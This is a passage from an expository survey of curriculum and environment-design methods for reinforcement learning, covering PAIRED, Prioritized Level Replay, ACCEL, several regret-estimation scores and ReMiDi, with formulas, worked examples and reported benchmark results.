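Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the learned adversary with a program that edits levels at random and keeps those with the largest difference in performance between the two agents. In the mazes, this did worse than the entropy bonus. It also did worse than ACCEL, a replay method that uses the same kind of editing but estimates regret from a single agent's errors in predicting its own return. The comparison with ACCEL suggests that the antagonist was a worse basis for choosing levels than the agent's own errors. *PACE* gives the inefficiency of training an explicit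 antagonist as the reason researchers turned to replay.

### What the designer still supplied

PAIRED automates the choice of individual levels. For the maze experiments, the designers still wrote the simulator and the reward, chose to make the start, goal and walls adjustable, and set the number of moves. They also had to find a way to build mazes that gave an untrained adversary a fair chance of producing solvable ones. For the hopper, they decided how strong the adversary could be and how fast its strength would grow.

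These decisions limit which failures the adversary can expose. It could put the goal on any free tile, so it could in principle expose an agent that always walks to one corner. But the goal was always a green square, so an agent that was looking for green things instead of the goal would have behaved perfectly in every maze the adversary could build.

In a closing statement on broader impact, Dennis and colleagues express the hope of "detecting troublesome cases before they appear in deployment settings". Their experiments instead tested whether agents trained on the adversary's levels do better on new ones. The adversary does produce troublesome cases during training, but it drops each one once the protagonist learns to handle it. An adversary that has settled on a narrow range of designs would also keep producing the same kind of failure. A developer who wanted a list of failures would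 have to save the levels as they appeared and work out what went wrong in each.

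## Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL: keeping and editing the levels that go badly

PAIRED's adversary is hard to train, and it stops generating each troublesome maze once the protagonist can handle it. Prioritized Level Replay needs no learned adversary. It draws levels at random, as domain randomization does, but stores the ones that look most useful for learning and replays them later. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels, which produces mazes that random drawing almost never would. In both methods, the stored levels are roughly a list of the agent's current weaknesses.

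### Storing the levels that the agent misjudges

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) uses games in which a program generates each level from a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same level. The method only needs to be able to reload a level and does not need access to the program's settings.

Before each attempt, the method randomly chooses whether to play a new level or replay an old one. After the attempt, it scores the level by the average size of the gap between the critic's predictions of future reward and the reward the agent then earned.

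Suppose an agent trains on three mazes. It has always failed the first, so the critic predicts 0, the agent earns 0, and the error is 0. It always solves the second, where the critic predicts 0.9 and the error is again close to 0. On the third, it earns 0.8 on about half its attempts and 0 on the rest, so the critic predicts about 0.4 and is off by about 0.4 every time. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel expected large errors mainly on levels like the third, at the limit of the agent's ability. Replaying these levels should then lead the agent from easier levels to harder ones without anyone rating their difficulty.

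A level's score goes out of date because it describes the agent as it was when it last played the level. The agent may since have learned to solve the level or forgotten how, so the method reserves part of the replay time for the levels played least recently, whatever their scores.

### Replay weights for a buffer of four levels

The store of levels is called the buffer. For each level the method records the score and the number of the attempt on which the agent last played it. The probability of replaying a level combines the two:

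P_replay = (1 − ρ) · P_S + ρ · P_C

P_S(i) = (1/rank_i)^(1/β) / Σ_j (1/rank_j)^(1/β)

P_C(i) = (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j)

P_S depends on the level's rank by score, with rank 1 for the highest score. The temperature β controls how strongly P_S favours the top ranks. P_C depends on staleness, c − C_i, where c is the current attempt and C_i is the attempt on which the agent last played level i. The staleness coefficient ρ sets the relative weight of P_S and P_C.

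Suppose the buffer holds four levels, the current attempt is number 100, β is 1 and ρ is 0.3.

| Level | Score | Rank | Last played | P_S | P_C | P_replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 98 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.351 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 96 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.10 | 3 | 90 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.187 |
| D | 0.05 | 4 | 76 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.264 |

Level A's probability is 0.7 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.351. Level D has the lowest score but the second-highest probability, because the agent has not played it for 24 attempts. Replaying D updates its score and reduces its staleness to almost zero.

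Only the order of the scores matters. If A's score were 4.0 instead of 0.40, the probabilities would be the same, so a wildly wrong prediction gets no extra weight beyond its rank. The temperature has a large effect, however. For the video games, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel chose β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1. With these settings, level A would get about 90% of the replays, level D 6%, and B and C the rest.

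When the supply of levels is unlimited, the buffer has a fixed size. Once it is full, a new level replaces the one with the lowest replay probability if the new level scores higher. In the table, the new level would replace C, not D, and would need a score above 0.10.

### Procgen: sixteen games and 200 levels

The main experiments used the Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. For each game, the agent trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then played 100 levels it had never seen, with ten runs using different random seeds. The researchers scaled the results so that the average test return from uniform sampling was 100. Prioritized Level Replay scored 128, and UCB-DrAC, the best earlier method, which alters the agent's images during training, scored 130. The two methods combined scored 176. Replay helped only when the sampling weights used both each level's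 score and its staleness.

Replay alone gave a statistically significant gain in 10 of the 16 games, and more than two fifths of the average gain came from a single game, BigFish, where the return rose from 3.7 to 10.9. In CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues found their proxy goal, replay raised the test return only from 8.6 to 8.8. Since the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that just runs right could have achieved the same return.

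Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel also used mazes whose levels fall into known grades of difficulty, which the method was not given. As training went on, the method gave more replay weight to the harder grades. In the harder of two sets of mazes with obstructed doors, this shift began after about 4,000 updates. Agents that replayed from a pool of only 6,000 mazes did better on test mazes than agents that drew uniformly from the full set of about four billion. This comparison rests on three training runs, but it suggests that which levels an agent repeats matters more than how many it sees.

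### Learning only from replayed levels

The original method came with no guarantee about the resulting agent. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) supplied one in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* by replacing the score with estimates closer to regret and updating the agent's network only after attempts on replayed levels. In this robust version, the agent still plays each new random level, but only so that the method can score it.

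The reason for discarding half the experience is that random levels pull the agent towards a different aim. An example adapted from the paper's proof makes this concrete. A level space contains two special levels and a great many ordinary ones, and the agent has four policies to choose from:

| Policy | Special level 1 | Special level 2 | Each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
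| Specialist 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generalist 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Generalist 2 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

An agent that picks one of the specialists at random for each attempt averages 0.5 on each special level. Its largest regret is 0.5, the lowest any policy can achieve. An agent that picks one of the generalists at random earns only 0.26 on the special levels, a regret of 0.74. But if half the training takes place on random levels, nearly all of them ordinary, and half on the two levels with the highest regret, the specialists average about 0.25 overall and the generalists 0.26. Training therefore favours the generalists, although their worst-case regret is much higher. If all training took place on the two special levels, the specialists would average 0.5 and the generalists 0.26.

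Jiang, Dennis and colleagues prove a general bound. Let p be the share of training on levels chosen for high regret, and let returns range from B⁻ to B⁺. At equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is within

2 · (B⁺ − B⁻) · (1 − p)

of the best achievable. In a maze, returns range from 0 to 1. With p = 0.5, the value used in their experiments, the bound is 1, which tells us nothing, because regret in a maze can never exceed 1. With p = 0.95 it would be 0.1. When the agent learns only from replayed levels, p is in effect 1 and the gap disappears.

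The proof treats replay and PAIRED as cases of one scheme, called dual curriculum design, in which a generator proposes levels and a curator chooses which of them to repeat. Domain randomization has a random generator and no curator, PAIRED has a learned generator and no curator, and replay has a random generator and a curator. A fourth combination, REPAIRED, uses PAIRED's adversary as the generator and gives each of the two agents its own buffer. REPAIRED and the robust version of replay, like PAIRED, produce a minimax regret policy at equilibrium, but none of the three has a proof that training reaches equilibrium.

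### Mazes and racing tracks

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues compared these methods in mazes and in a car-racing game. In the maze experiments, agents trained for 250 million steps in mazes with up to 25 wall tiles, then attempted eight kinds of test maze. In the racing game, which Mediratta and colleagues later used, the tests were 20 Formula 1 circuits too complicated to draw with the 12 points that define a training track. Each method had ten training runs.

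| Method | Levels the agent learns from | Mean return, mazes | Mean return, racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Random | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | Built by the adversary | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | Replayed, built by the adversary | 0.4 | 293 |
| Original replay | Random and replayed | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust replay | Replayed only | 0.6 | 534 |

The racing result is better evidence than the maze result that an agent can learn more from fewer updates. Both versions of replay used the same number of simulator steps in racing, so the robust version updated its network half as often, and it still did clearly better. In the mazes, the difference was statistically significant only when the robust version had as many updates as the original, which took 500 million steps instead of 250 million. Its mean return was then 0.7.

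With 50 tiles, domain randomization and all the replay methods solved nearly every test maze after 500 million steps, so the researchers chose a 25-tile limit, where the methods could differ. They also point out that Dennis and colleagues had trained their domain randomization baseline with 25 tiles and PAIRED with 50. When both had 50, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. The unequal limits probably explain part of PAIRED's early advantage.

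Selecting from randomly drawn levels thus worked better than training a network to build them. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues suggest that regret in these mazes depends on only a few features of the layout, so random search soon finds high-regret levels. Replay took about 100 hours of computing per maze run, less than the 160 for PAIRED but more than the 40 for domain randomization.

### Editing a maze step by step

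Random sampling finds fewer useful levels as the agent improves, because harder levels usually need more structure. For example, if a generator places 25 wall tiles at random among the 169 free tiles of a standard maze, a straight, unbroken wall of ten tiles appears in about one maze in 12 million. A training run of 250 million steps samples perhaps one or two million new mazes, so it will probably never produce such a wall, and replay can only repeat mazes that have already been sampled.

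ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) builds such structures gradually. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) added one step to the robust version of replay. After the agent has trained on a replayed level, the method copies the level with a few random changes. The agent plays the copy without learning from it, and the copy enters the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough. In the mazes, the first levels are empty rooms, and an edit adds or removes wall tiles or moves the goal.

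Here is how one maze might develop, with invented scores. Suppose a level needs a score above 0.15 to enter the buffer.

| Maze | Copy of | Change | Agent's attempts | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Empty room | Sometimes reaches the goal, after wandering | 0.30 | Stored |
| 2 | 1 | Two walls beside the goal | Sometimes finds a way round | 0.35 | Stored |
| 3 | 2 | Two more walls, which seal off the goal | Never reaches it | 0 | Discarded |
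| 4 | 2 | Three walls, which form a barrier | Reaches the goal once in a while | 0.40 | Stored |
| 5 | 4 | Goal moved next to the start | Always reaches it at once | 0.02 | Discarded |
| 6 | 4 | Goal moved to the far side of the barrier | Occasionally reaches it | 0.38 | Stored |

The barrier in maze 4, which nobody designed, survived because the agent did badly there but could still occasionally succeed. The sealed maze scores zero because the estimate counts only attempts that go better than the critic predicted. As the agent practises on mazes 2 and 4, their scores fall, and newer copies eventually replace the mazes in the buffer.

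Parker-Holder and colleagues traced real lineages of this kind. In one, on a small grid with lava, the agent began with a direct path to the goal. Successive edits narrowed the path and then filled it in, so the agent had to go around. They also followed a maze to its 63rd generation and used levels from that lineage to test versions of the agent saved after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 training updates. All four versions solved the 27th generation, but only the later two did well on the 63rd.

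ACCEL relies on the assumption that levels a few edits apart have similar regret. This is only roughly true of mazes, where changing one tile can seal off the goal or add thirty steps to a route. But the assumption doesn't have to hold for every edit, because ACCEL keeps only the high-regret copies. The agent uses some attempts on the low-regret ones and learns nothing from them.

### Mazes and a walking robot

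Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ACCEL on 12 maze layouts, with five training runs per method and 100 trials on each layout. They also trained a simulated two-legged robot on terrain with stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground, which eight settings determined. They did ten runs per method, and a return of about 300 counts as solving the terrain. The table gives the average over six kinds of terrain.

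| Method | Test mazes solved | Robot's mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-return adversary | 5% | −6 |
| PAIRED | 39% | −3 |
| Domain randomization | 62% | 61 |
| Robust replay | 71% | 103 |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | 88% | 141 |
| ACCEL, starting from simple levels | 90% | 203 |

The maze figures for PAIRED and the lowest-return adversary come from earlier experiments by Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. The gain over replay is more convincing, because the researchers also tested replacing the edited levels with an equal number of extra random ones. After 10,000 updates, agents trained with editing solved 79% of the test mazes, and agents trained without it solved 58%. When a trained network chose the edits instead of making them at random, the figure was slightly lower, at 74%.

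ACCEL's agents also did better than replay's in mazes far larger than any they had trained on. In random mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, they reached the goal in 53% of trials, compared with 25% for replay's. ACCEL's agents mostly followed the left-hand wall. At 101 by 101 tiles, the success rates fell to 8% for ACCEL and 4% for replay.

Starting with simple levels made almost no difference in the mazes but a large difference for the robot. Most random terrain was too hard for a beginner. The robot loses 100 points for falling over, and Parker-Holder and colleagues suspect that agents faced with such terrain learned to stay upright instead of moving forward. Hard terrain early in training would be enough to make a robot stand still, which a developer might mistake for a sign of a wrong goal.

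An earlier method, POET, also evolved terrain for this robot, together with a population of agents. POET needed hand-set limits on the agent's return to avoid levels that were too easy or too hard, while ACCEL uses estimated regret instead. On five of the settings, ACCEL produced growing numbers of levels that met POET's criteria for "extremely challenging", with less than half a percent of POET's simulated steps. But ACCEL's agents solved only 12% of newly drawn extremely challenging levels, compared with 1% for replay.

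### Baselines in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods still use both as baselines. *TRACED* (2025) presents another estimate of regret and includes robust replay and ACCEL among its baselines, running them with published code. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used them for pairs of instructions and rooms, with a buffer of 50,000 levels and, for ACCEL, 7 to 10 edits at a time. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) describe ACCEL as the state of the art and compare their method with it and with a version that never revisits a level. They object that such methods assume an unlimited supply of training levels, and report that their method outperforms ACCEL when the supply is limited.

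*PACE* acknowledges strong results for both methods but points out that a score calculated from the critic's errors can be distorted when the critic is poor. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) runs robust replay, ACCEL and several variants on simulated four-legged robots. The question in its title is also worth asking about the walking robot. Replacing replay with ACCEL started from random levels raised that robot's return by 38 points, while starting ACCEL from simple levels raised it by 62.

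### Levels that the search cannot reach

Replay can only choose among levels the generator has produced, but it can make a rare level common in training. If one level in a thousand has the cheese away from the corner, domain randomization makes a thousandth of its attempts there, whereas replay could make far more if the level gets a high score. Replay can't provide such a level if the generator never moves the cheese. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their methods depend entirely on the levels the generator proposes, and that choosing which settings to make adjustable can be difficult.

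The search can vary more than a level's layout. In *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), which uses the same kind of buffer, each new level also has a random attempt length. A search that varied attempt length could in principle have exposed the agent that kept collecting shields once attempts became longer, a failure Shah and colleagues found by hand.

ACCEL can produce levels that the generator is unlikely to draw, but only through edits that its rules allow. For the robot, each edit raises or lowers one setting by a fixed amount. Raising the maximum stump height from its starting value of 0.4 to the limit of 5 takes at least 23 edits of 0.2 each, and no edit can exceed the limit. In the version with five settings, stairs never appeared in training, and ACCEL's agents solved 12% of test levels with stairs, compared with 73% of those with rough ground.

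An edit rule that adds and removes walls but never moves the goal would leave the cheese where the first level put it. Even when the rules allow a level, the search may not reach it, because every intermediate level has to score high enough to stay in the buffer. If a proxy goal lowers the agent's return only after several edits, the intermediate levels have low regret and the method discards them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later tested different edit rules on agents with proxy goals.

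### Opening the buffer

At the end of training, the buffer holds thousands of levels (4,000 in the maze experiments of Jiang, Dennis and colleagues), each with a score and the number of the attempt on which the agent last played it. The buffer does not record what the agent did on each level, so a developer who wants to know whether the agent got lost or walked confidently to the wrong place has to load the level and watch the agent play it.

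Parker-Holder and colleagues looked at the 100 highest-scoring levels at several points in training and found that the robot could solve many of them. A high score often means that the agent is still learning to solve a level reliably. Levels that it fails every time may be missing from the high-scoring ones, because the critic learns to predict the failure and the score drops.

The levels may also be near-copies of one another. In the lava grid, Parker-Holder and colleagues measured what share of the highest-scoring levels descended from ten starting levels. The share was much larger with a buffer of 4,000 levels and no new random levels than with a buffer of 10,000 and some new random levels, and the agent trained with the less varied buffer did worse on test levels. The researchers suggest that larger level spaces may need a method that actively seeks variety. *TRACED* describes one such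 method, CENIE, which selects levels for novelty as well as regret.

The buffer, like PAIRED's adversary, tends to drop a level once the agent learns to solve it, so a developer who wanted a full record would have to save copies of the buffer regularly.

ACCEL's buffer has one advantage over Prioritized Level Replay's for a developer trying to find out why an agent fails. If the developer records which level each copy came from, some pairs will consist of a maze that the agent solves and an edited version that it fails. Comparing the two is like the test Langosco and colleagues ran by moving the cheese, except that the developer doesn't have to guess what to change. A single edit would make the cause fairly clear, but with 7 to 10 edits at a time, as in the experiments of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, the developer would have to undo them one by one to find out which mattered.

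## Scoring failure when the best possible result is unknown

Calculating regret requires the best possible return on a level, which researchers rarely know, because finding it would mean training an expert on every level. PAIRED uses a second agent's return in its place. Replay methods train only one agent, so they estimate regret from that agent's own attempts. They use this estimate to choose which levels to keep in the buffer, so a poor estimate makes the buffer an unreliable record of the agent's weaknesses.

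### Four substitutes for regret

Three of the four scores in use rely on the critic, written V, which predicts future reward. After each step, the agent can compare the critic's old prediction with what it now knows:

δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is the reward and s_t is the state at step t. The difference δ_t is positive if the step went better than the critic predicted and negative if it went worse.

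Positive value loss (PVL) adds up these differences from each step to the end of the attempt, replaces negative totals with zero, and averages over the T steps:

PVL = (1/T) · Σ_t max(0, Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) · δ_k)

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later differences. An attempt that beats the prediction is evidence that the agent can do better on the level than it usually does. But an attempt that falls short of the prediction adds little or nothing to the score, so a hard level, where most attempts fall short, tends to get a low score.

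Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) replaces the best possible return with R_max, the highest return the agent has ever earned on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) · Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t))

R_max is a good stand-in for the best possible result only if the agent has already done well on the level at least once. The score also suits only environments where all the reward comes at the end of an attempt, because R_max counts reward from the whole attempt, while V(s_t) estimates only the reward still to come.

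Learnability does without the critic. If the agent solves a level in a share p of its attempts, then

Learnability = p · (1 − p)

The score p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, is highest, at 0.25, when the agent solves the level half the time, and zero when it always or never solves it. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) justifies the score as an expected gain, with p as the chance that an attempt provides a success to learn from and 1 − p as the room left for improvement. Estimating p requires several attempts per level, and the score applies only where every attempt either succeeds or fails. It is also a poor measure of how badly the agent does, because a level that the agent solves 10% of the time gets the same score, 0.09, as one that it solves 90% of the time.

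*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* proposed a fourth score, maximised negative advantage (MNA), to pick out harder levels than PVL and MaxMC do. It starts from the return that the agent can expect from step t onwards, as estimated n steps later:

E_t(n) = r_t + γ · r_{t+1} + … + γ^(n−1) · r_{t+n−1} + γ^n · V(s_{t+n})

This is the reward earned in those n steps plus the critic's prediction for the rest. The next quantity is how far the estimate has fallen from its highest point:

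G_t(n) = max(E_t(0), …, E_t(n)) − E_t(n)

Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 at the start of a maze, 0.7 at a junction, and 0.2 once the agent has turned into a dead end. Ignoring discounting, the fall is 0.5. If nothing in the maze is random, a policy could repeat the moves that led to the junction and collect 0.7 on average from there. The best possible return is therefore at least 0.7, provided that the critic is right about the junction. The full score averages the falls over n and over all the steps of the attempt:

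MNA = C · (1/T) · Σ_t (1 − λ) · Σ_n λ^n · G_t(n)

C is 0 if the agent has never solved the level and 1 otherwise. Without this factor, an impossible maze would get a high score if the critic's value estimates for it were high. However, a solvable maze that the agent has never solved also scores zero.

### Five mazes and an undiscerning critic

An invented example shows how far the scores can disagree. An agent earns an undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. It sees only a few cells at a time, so all the mazes look alike and its critic predicts 0.6 at every step in each one. Each score uses rewards through the end of the attempt, and the table shows averages over many attempts.

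| Maze | Success rate | True regret | PVL | MaxMC | Learnability | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly mastered | 95% | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Solved half the time | 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Rarely solved | 10% | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Solvable, never solved | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |

PVL ranks the first three mazes in exactly the wrong order, because every success beats the critic's prediction by 0.4 and successes are most common in the maze that the agent has nearly mastered. MaxMC gives these three mazes the same score, because the agent has solved each of them at least once and the critic's prediction never changes. Learnability is highest for the maze that the agent solves half the time, while MNA ranks the three mazes correctly.

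Every score is at its lowest in the last two rows. This is correct for the impossible maze, but the fourth maze is the agent's worst failure. None of the scores can distinguish the two mazes, because the agent's attempts look the same in both.

Most of the disagreement comes from the critic's errors. If the critic predicted each maze's true success rate, PVL and MNA would both equal learnability, and MaxMC would equal the true regret on every maze that the agent had ever solved.

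### Comparing the scores with success rates

Rutherford and colleagues compared the scores with success rates in a navigation task, in which a simulated wheeled robot drives to a goal past obstacles using distance readings from a laser scanner. They took the best agent they had trained with MaxMC replay and gathered 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent on these levels again to measure its scores and success rates.

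MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered often scored as high as those it solved half the time. The researchers suspect that the critic causes these problems, since future reward is hard to predict from a partial view of the level.

They conclude that the scores correlate with success rate rather than regret, although they did not measure regret directly. The inference is reasonable because, on a solvable level where the agent either reaches the goal or doesn't, regret is roughly 1 − p, where p is the success rate, so a score that rises with p falls as regret rises. Still, the correlation was slight, and it comes from one agent in one environment.

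The contents of the buffers are stronger evidence, because they were mostly levels the agent could already solve. Averaged over training, the agent solved the levels in its Prioritized Level Replay buffers about 85% of the time and those in its ACCEL buffers 94% to 97% of the time. Mean learnability was 0.01 or 0.02 out of a maximum of 0.25.

### Sampling for learnability

Rutherford and colleagues propose a remedy, Sampling for Learnability, that is simpler than replay. In the maze experiments, the method draws 25,000 random levels, runs the agent on each to measure its success rate, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent trains for a while on an equal mix of these and new random levels, then the method discards the selected levels and repeats the process. The agent solved the selected levels about 59% of the time.

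Measuring success rates takes many extra attempts, but attempts without learning run quickly on modern hardware. A training run in the navigation task took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL and 98 for the version of ACCEL that learns only from replayed levels. The method would take much longer in an environment that cannot run thousands of copies in parallel.

Rutherford and colleagues also objected to the usual tests on a few hand-built levels, which are arbitrary and say little about the worst case. They evaluated each trained agent on its own worst levels instead:

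1. Draw 10,000 random levels that are solvable.
2. Let the agent attempt each one ten times.
3. Pick out the levels with the lowest success rates, for example the worst 1%.
4. Run the agent on those levels again and report its average success rate.

The second run is necessary because some levels end up in the worst 1% through bad luck alone.

In the navigation task, all the methods did about equally well on average over the 10,000 levels, but agents trained on high-learnability levels did better on their worst levels. Results were similar in mazes, where most methods were close on the hand-built tests. Sampling for learnability also beat replay and domain randomization on a benchmark with millions of different rule sets. When four robots shared a map, the earlier methods did no better than domain randomization, while sampling for learnability did clearly better. Its advantage disappeared,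 however, on mazes with half the usual maximum number of walls.

This evaluation is more useful than a training buffer for a developer looking for failures, because it tests a finished agent and ranks levels by how badly the agent does. However, it can only find failures in the levels that are randomly sampled. If one level in a million exposes a serious failure, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a level.

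Rutherford and colleagues also tested regret itself. They trained agents on levels ranked by failure rate, 1 − p, using only levels known to be solvable so that the ranking closely matched true regret. These agents did as well as those trained on high-learnability levels. When impossible levels were included, the method did poorly because it selected them. Regret therefore seems to be a sound target that is hard to estimate. In a maze, a simple path search can tell whether the goal is reachable, so a developer could rank the solvable levels by failure rate. Most tasks have no such check.

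The exact shape of the learnability formula matters less than the fact that it gives zero to levels the agent always solves or always fails. In the navigation task and on the rule-set benchmark, giving the same score to every level the agent solves only some of the time worked less well than the standard formula but better than the earlier methods.

### Training an adversary on the scores

Replay only ranks levels that a random generator draws, so the generator still provides some variety when the score is poor. An adversary that learns to build high-scoring levels depends much more on the score. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* tested this by training the same adversary on PVL, MaxMC and MNA in turn. With PVL or MaxMC, the resulting agents did no better than agents trained by domain randomization, and generally did worse.

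The adversary in these tests, DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation), builds each maze while the agent walks through it. The grid starts blank, and whenever the agent's five-by-five view includes blank cells, DEGen fills them with walls, floor, the goal or other objects before the agent moves again. PAIRED's adversary gets one reward for a whole maze, whereas DEGen gets a reward for each addition, equal to the part of the score that comes from the steps just after it. This makes it easier for DEGen to learn which tiles mattered. DEGen also doesn't build areas that the agent never sees.

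The main tests used the standard mazes and the version with a key and a locked door, where PAIRED had done badly. The table gives the share of eight hand-built test mazes that agents solved, averaged over eight training runs. The agents in the last two columns trained in larger mazes but took the same tests.

| Method and score | Standard mazes | Key mazes, 13×13 | Key mazes, 17×17 | Key mazes, 21×21 |
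|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.76 | 0.52 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sampling for Learnability | 0.88 | 0.68 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Replay, PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Replay, MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Replay, MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| ACCEL, PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | Not tested | Not tested |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | Not tested | Not tested |
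| ACCEL, MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| DEGen, MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

MNA beat the older scores in the standard mazes, with both replay and ACCEL, but the choice of score mattered far more when a few levels required a new skill. Agents trained using replay with PVL solved 3% of the key mazes, far fewer than agents trained with domain randomization, while those trained using replay with MNA solved 84%. Sampling for Learnability gave a result between those of PVL and MNA. The paper suggests that success rate is too crude a signal here because it records only how each attempt ends.

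In a larger maze, randomly placed keys and doors less often produce a level that requires the key, so replay has fewer useful levels to choose from. DEGen can build such levels without relying on random placement, but it led by only one percentage point at 17×17 and won clearly only at 21×21. Agents in the two larger sizes also trained for half as many updates, which probably explains part of the drop for replay and ACCEL. On the 13×13 mazes, DEGen took about 26 hours per run, compared with 7 for replay and 6 for ACCEL, and the faster methods were not given extra training to make up for the difference.

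MNA is not always the best score. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares, ACCEL solved 51% of the test levels with MaxMC and only 21% with MNA. DEGen solved 49%. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a level impossible, and many of the rest are probably hard. When hard levels are already plentiful, a score that favors the hardest ones may help little. Every method failed on the same four of the twenty test levels.

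DEGen's mazes are also awkward to inspect, because the parts that the agent never saw do not exist. Running its adversary requires knowing exactly which settings determine what the agent sees next, which is easy on a grid and much harder in a 3D game or with a real robot.

### Regret that practice cannot remove

Even an exact measure of regret can misdirect the search. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of levels with two kinds of maze. In a T-maze, the agent must turn left or right at a junction without any sign of where the goal is. It earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. In the other, ordinary mazes, the agent can find the goal by exploring and earns at most 0.9.

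An agent that guesses at the junction earns 0 on average, while a policy that turns the correct way would earn 1, so the agent's regret is 1. Always turning left is no better, since it gives a regret of 0 on one T-maze and 2 on the other. The two T-mazes look identical to the agent, so no amount of training can bring its largest regret below 1, and this remaining regret is called irreducible regret.

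On an ordinary maze, regret cannot exceed 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret will therefore choose each of the two T-mazes half the time and never offer an ordinary maze. The agent then satisfies the minimax regret criterion even if it cannot solve any ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Better convergence, of the kind Monette and colleagues set out to prove, would not fix it because the stagnation is a property of the equilibrium.

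Their refinement keeps the minimax regret policy where it applies and goes on training elsewhere:

1. Train the agent and the adversary to equilibrium as usual.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary chose. In the example, this fixes the guess at the T-junction.
3. Remove those levels and play the game again on the rest. The agent may change its behaviour only in situations that step 2 did not fix.
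4. Repeat until the adversary has chosen every level at some point.

Beukman and colleagues prove that each round leaves regret unchanged on the levels from earlier rounds and cannot raise the highest regret on the remaining levels. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates the procedure by training for a fixed amount and starting a new buffer each round. It rejects a level if everything the agent experiences there could also have happened on a level from an earlier buffer.

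In the T-maze experiment, replay that used the exact regret as its score trained almost only on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary mazes. ReMiDi moved on from T-mazes after the first round and did much better.

A second experiment used a game with 64 levers, in which the one correct lever earns 1 and any other earns −1. The adversary may hide the answer, which multiplies these rewards by ten. An agent that guesses has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while regret can never exceed 2 when the answer is visible. Replay almost never showed the agent a visible answer, so the agent did not learn to pull the correct lever even when the answer was visible. The ReMiDi agent always pulled the correct lever when it could see the answer, and guessed as well as the replay agent when it could not.

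Beukman and colleagues built these level spaces to contain irreducible regret, and they say it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that the usual scores measure regret badly. The problem should become more common as the scores improve and the environments become richer. ReMiDi also requires knowing which experiences are possible on each level. This is feasible for small games but often impractical elsewhere.

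Learnability can have the same problem. An agent that guesses at the T-junction succeeds half the time, so the T-maze keeps the highest possible learnability, 0.25, however long the agent trains. The problem would be smaller in the lever game, where a guess succeeds once in 64 attempts and learnability is only about 0.015.

Irreducible regret is only one possible reason an agent stops improving on a high-scoring level. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents with Prioritized Level Replay on Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics puzzles. In the most complex version, PVL scores stayed high while learnability and the success rate stayed low. They did not establish that the regret was irreducible, but they found two problems in the agent's network. Its weights kept growing, and the critic, which PVL depends on, became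 worse at ranking situations by how well they would turn out.

Limiting the size of the weights and having the critic predict a distribution of values instead of a single number improved results without any change to how replay chose levels. These changes also lowered the PVL scores. On some levels where the agent seems to keep failing, the cause may therefore be that its network has partly lost its ability to learn.

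### Levels written as code

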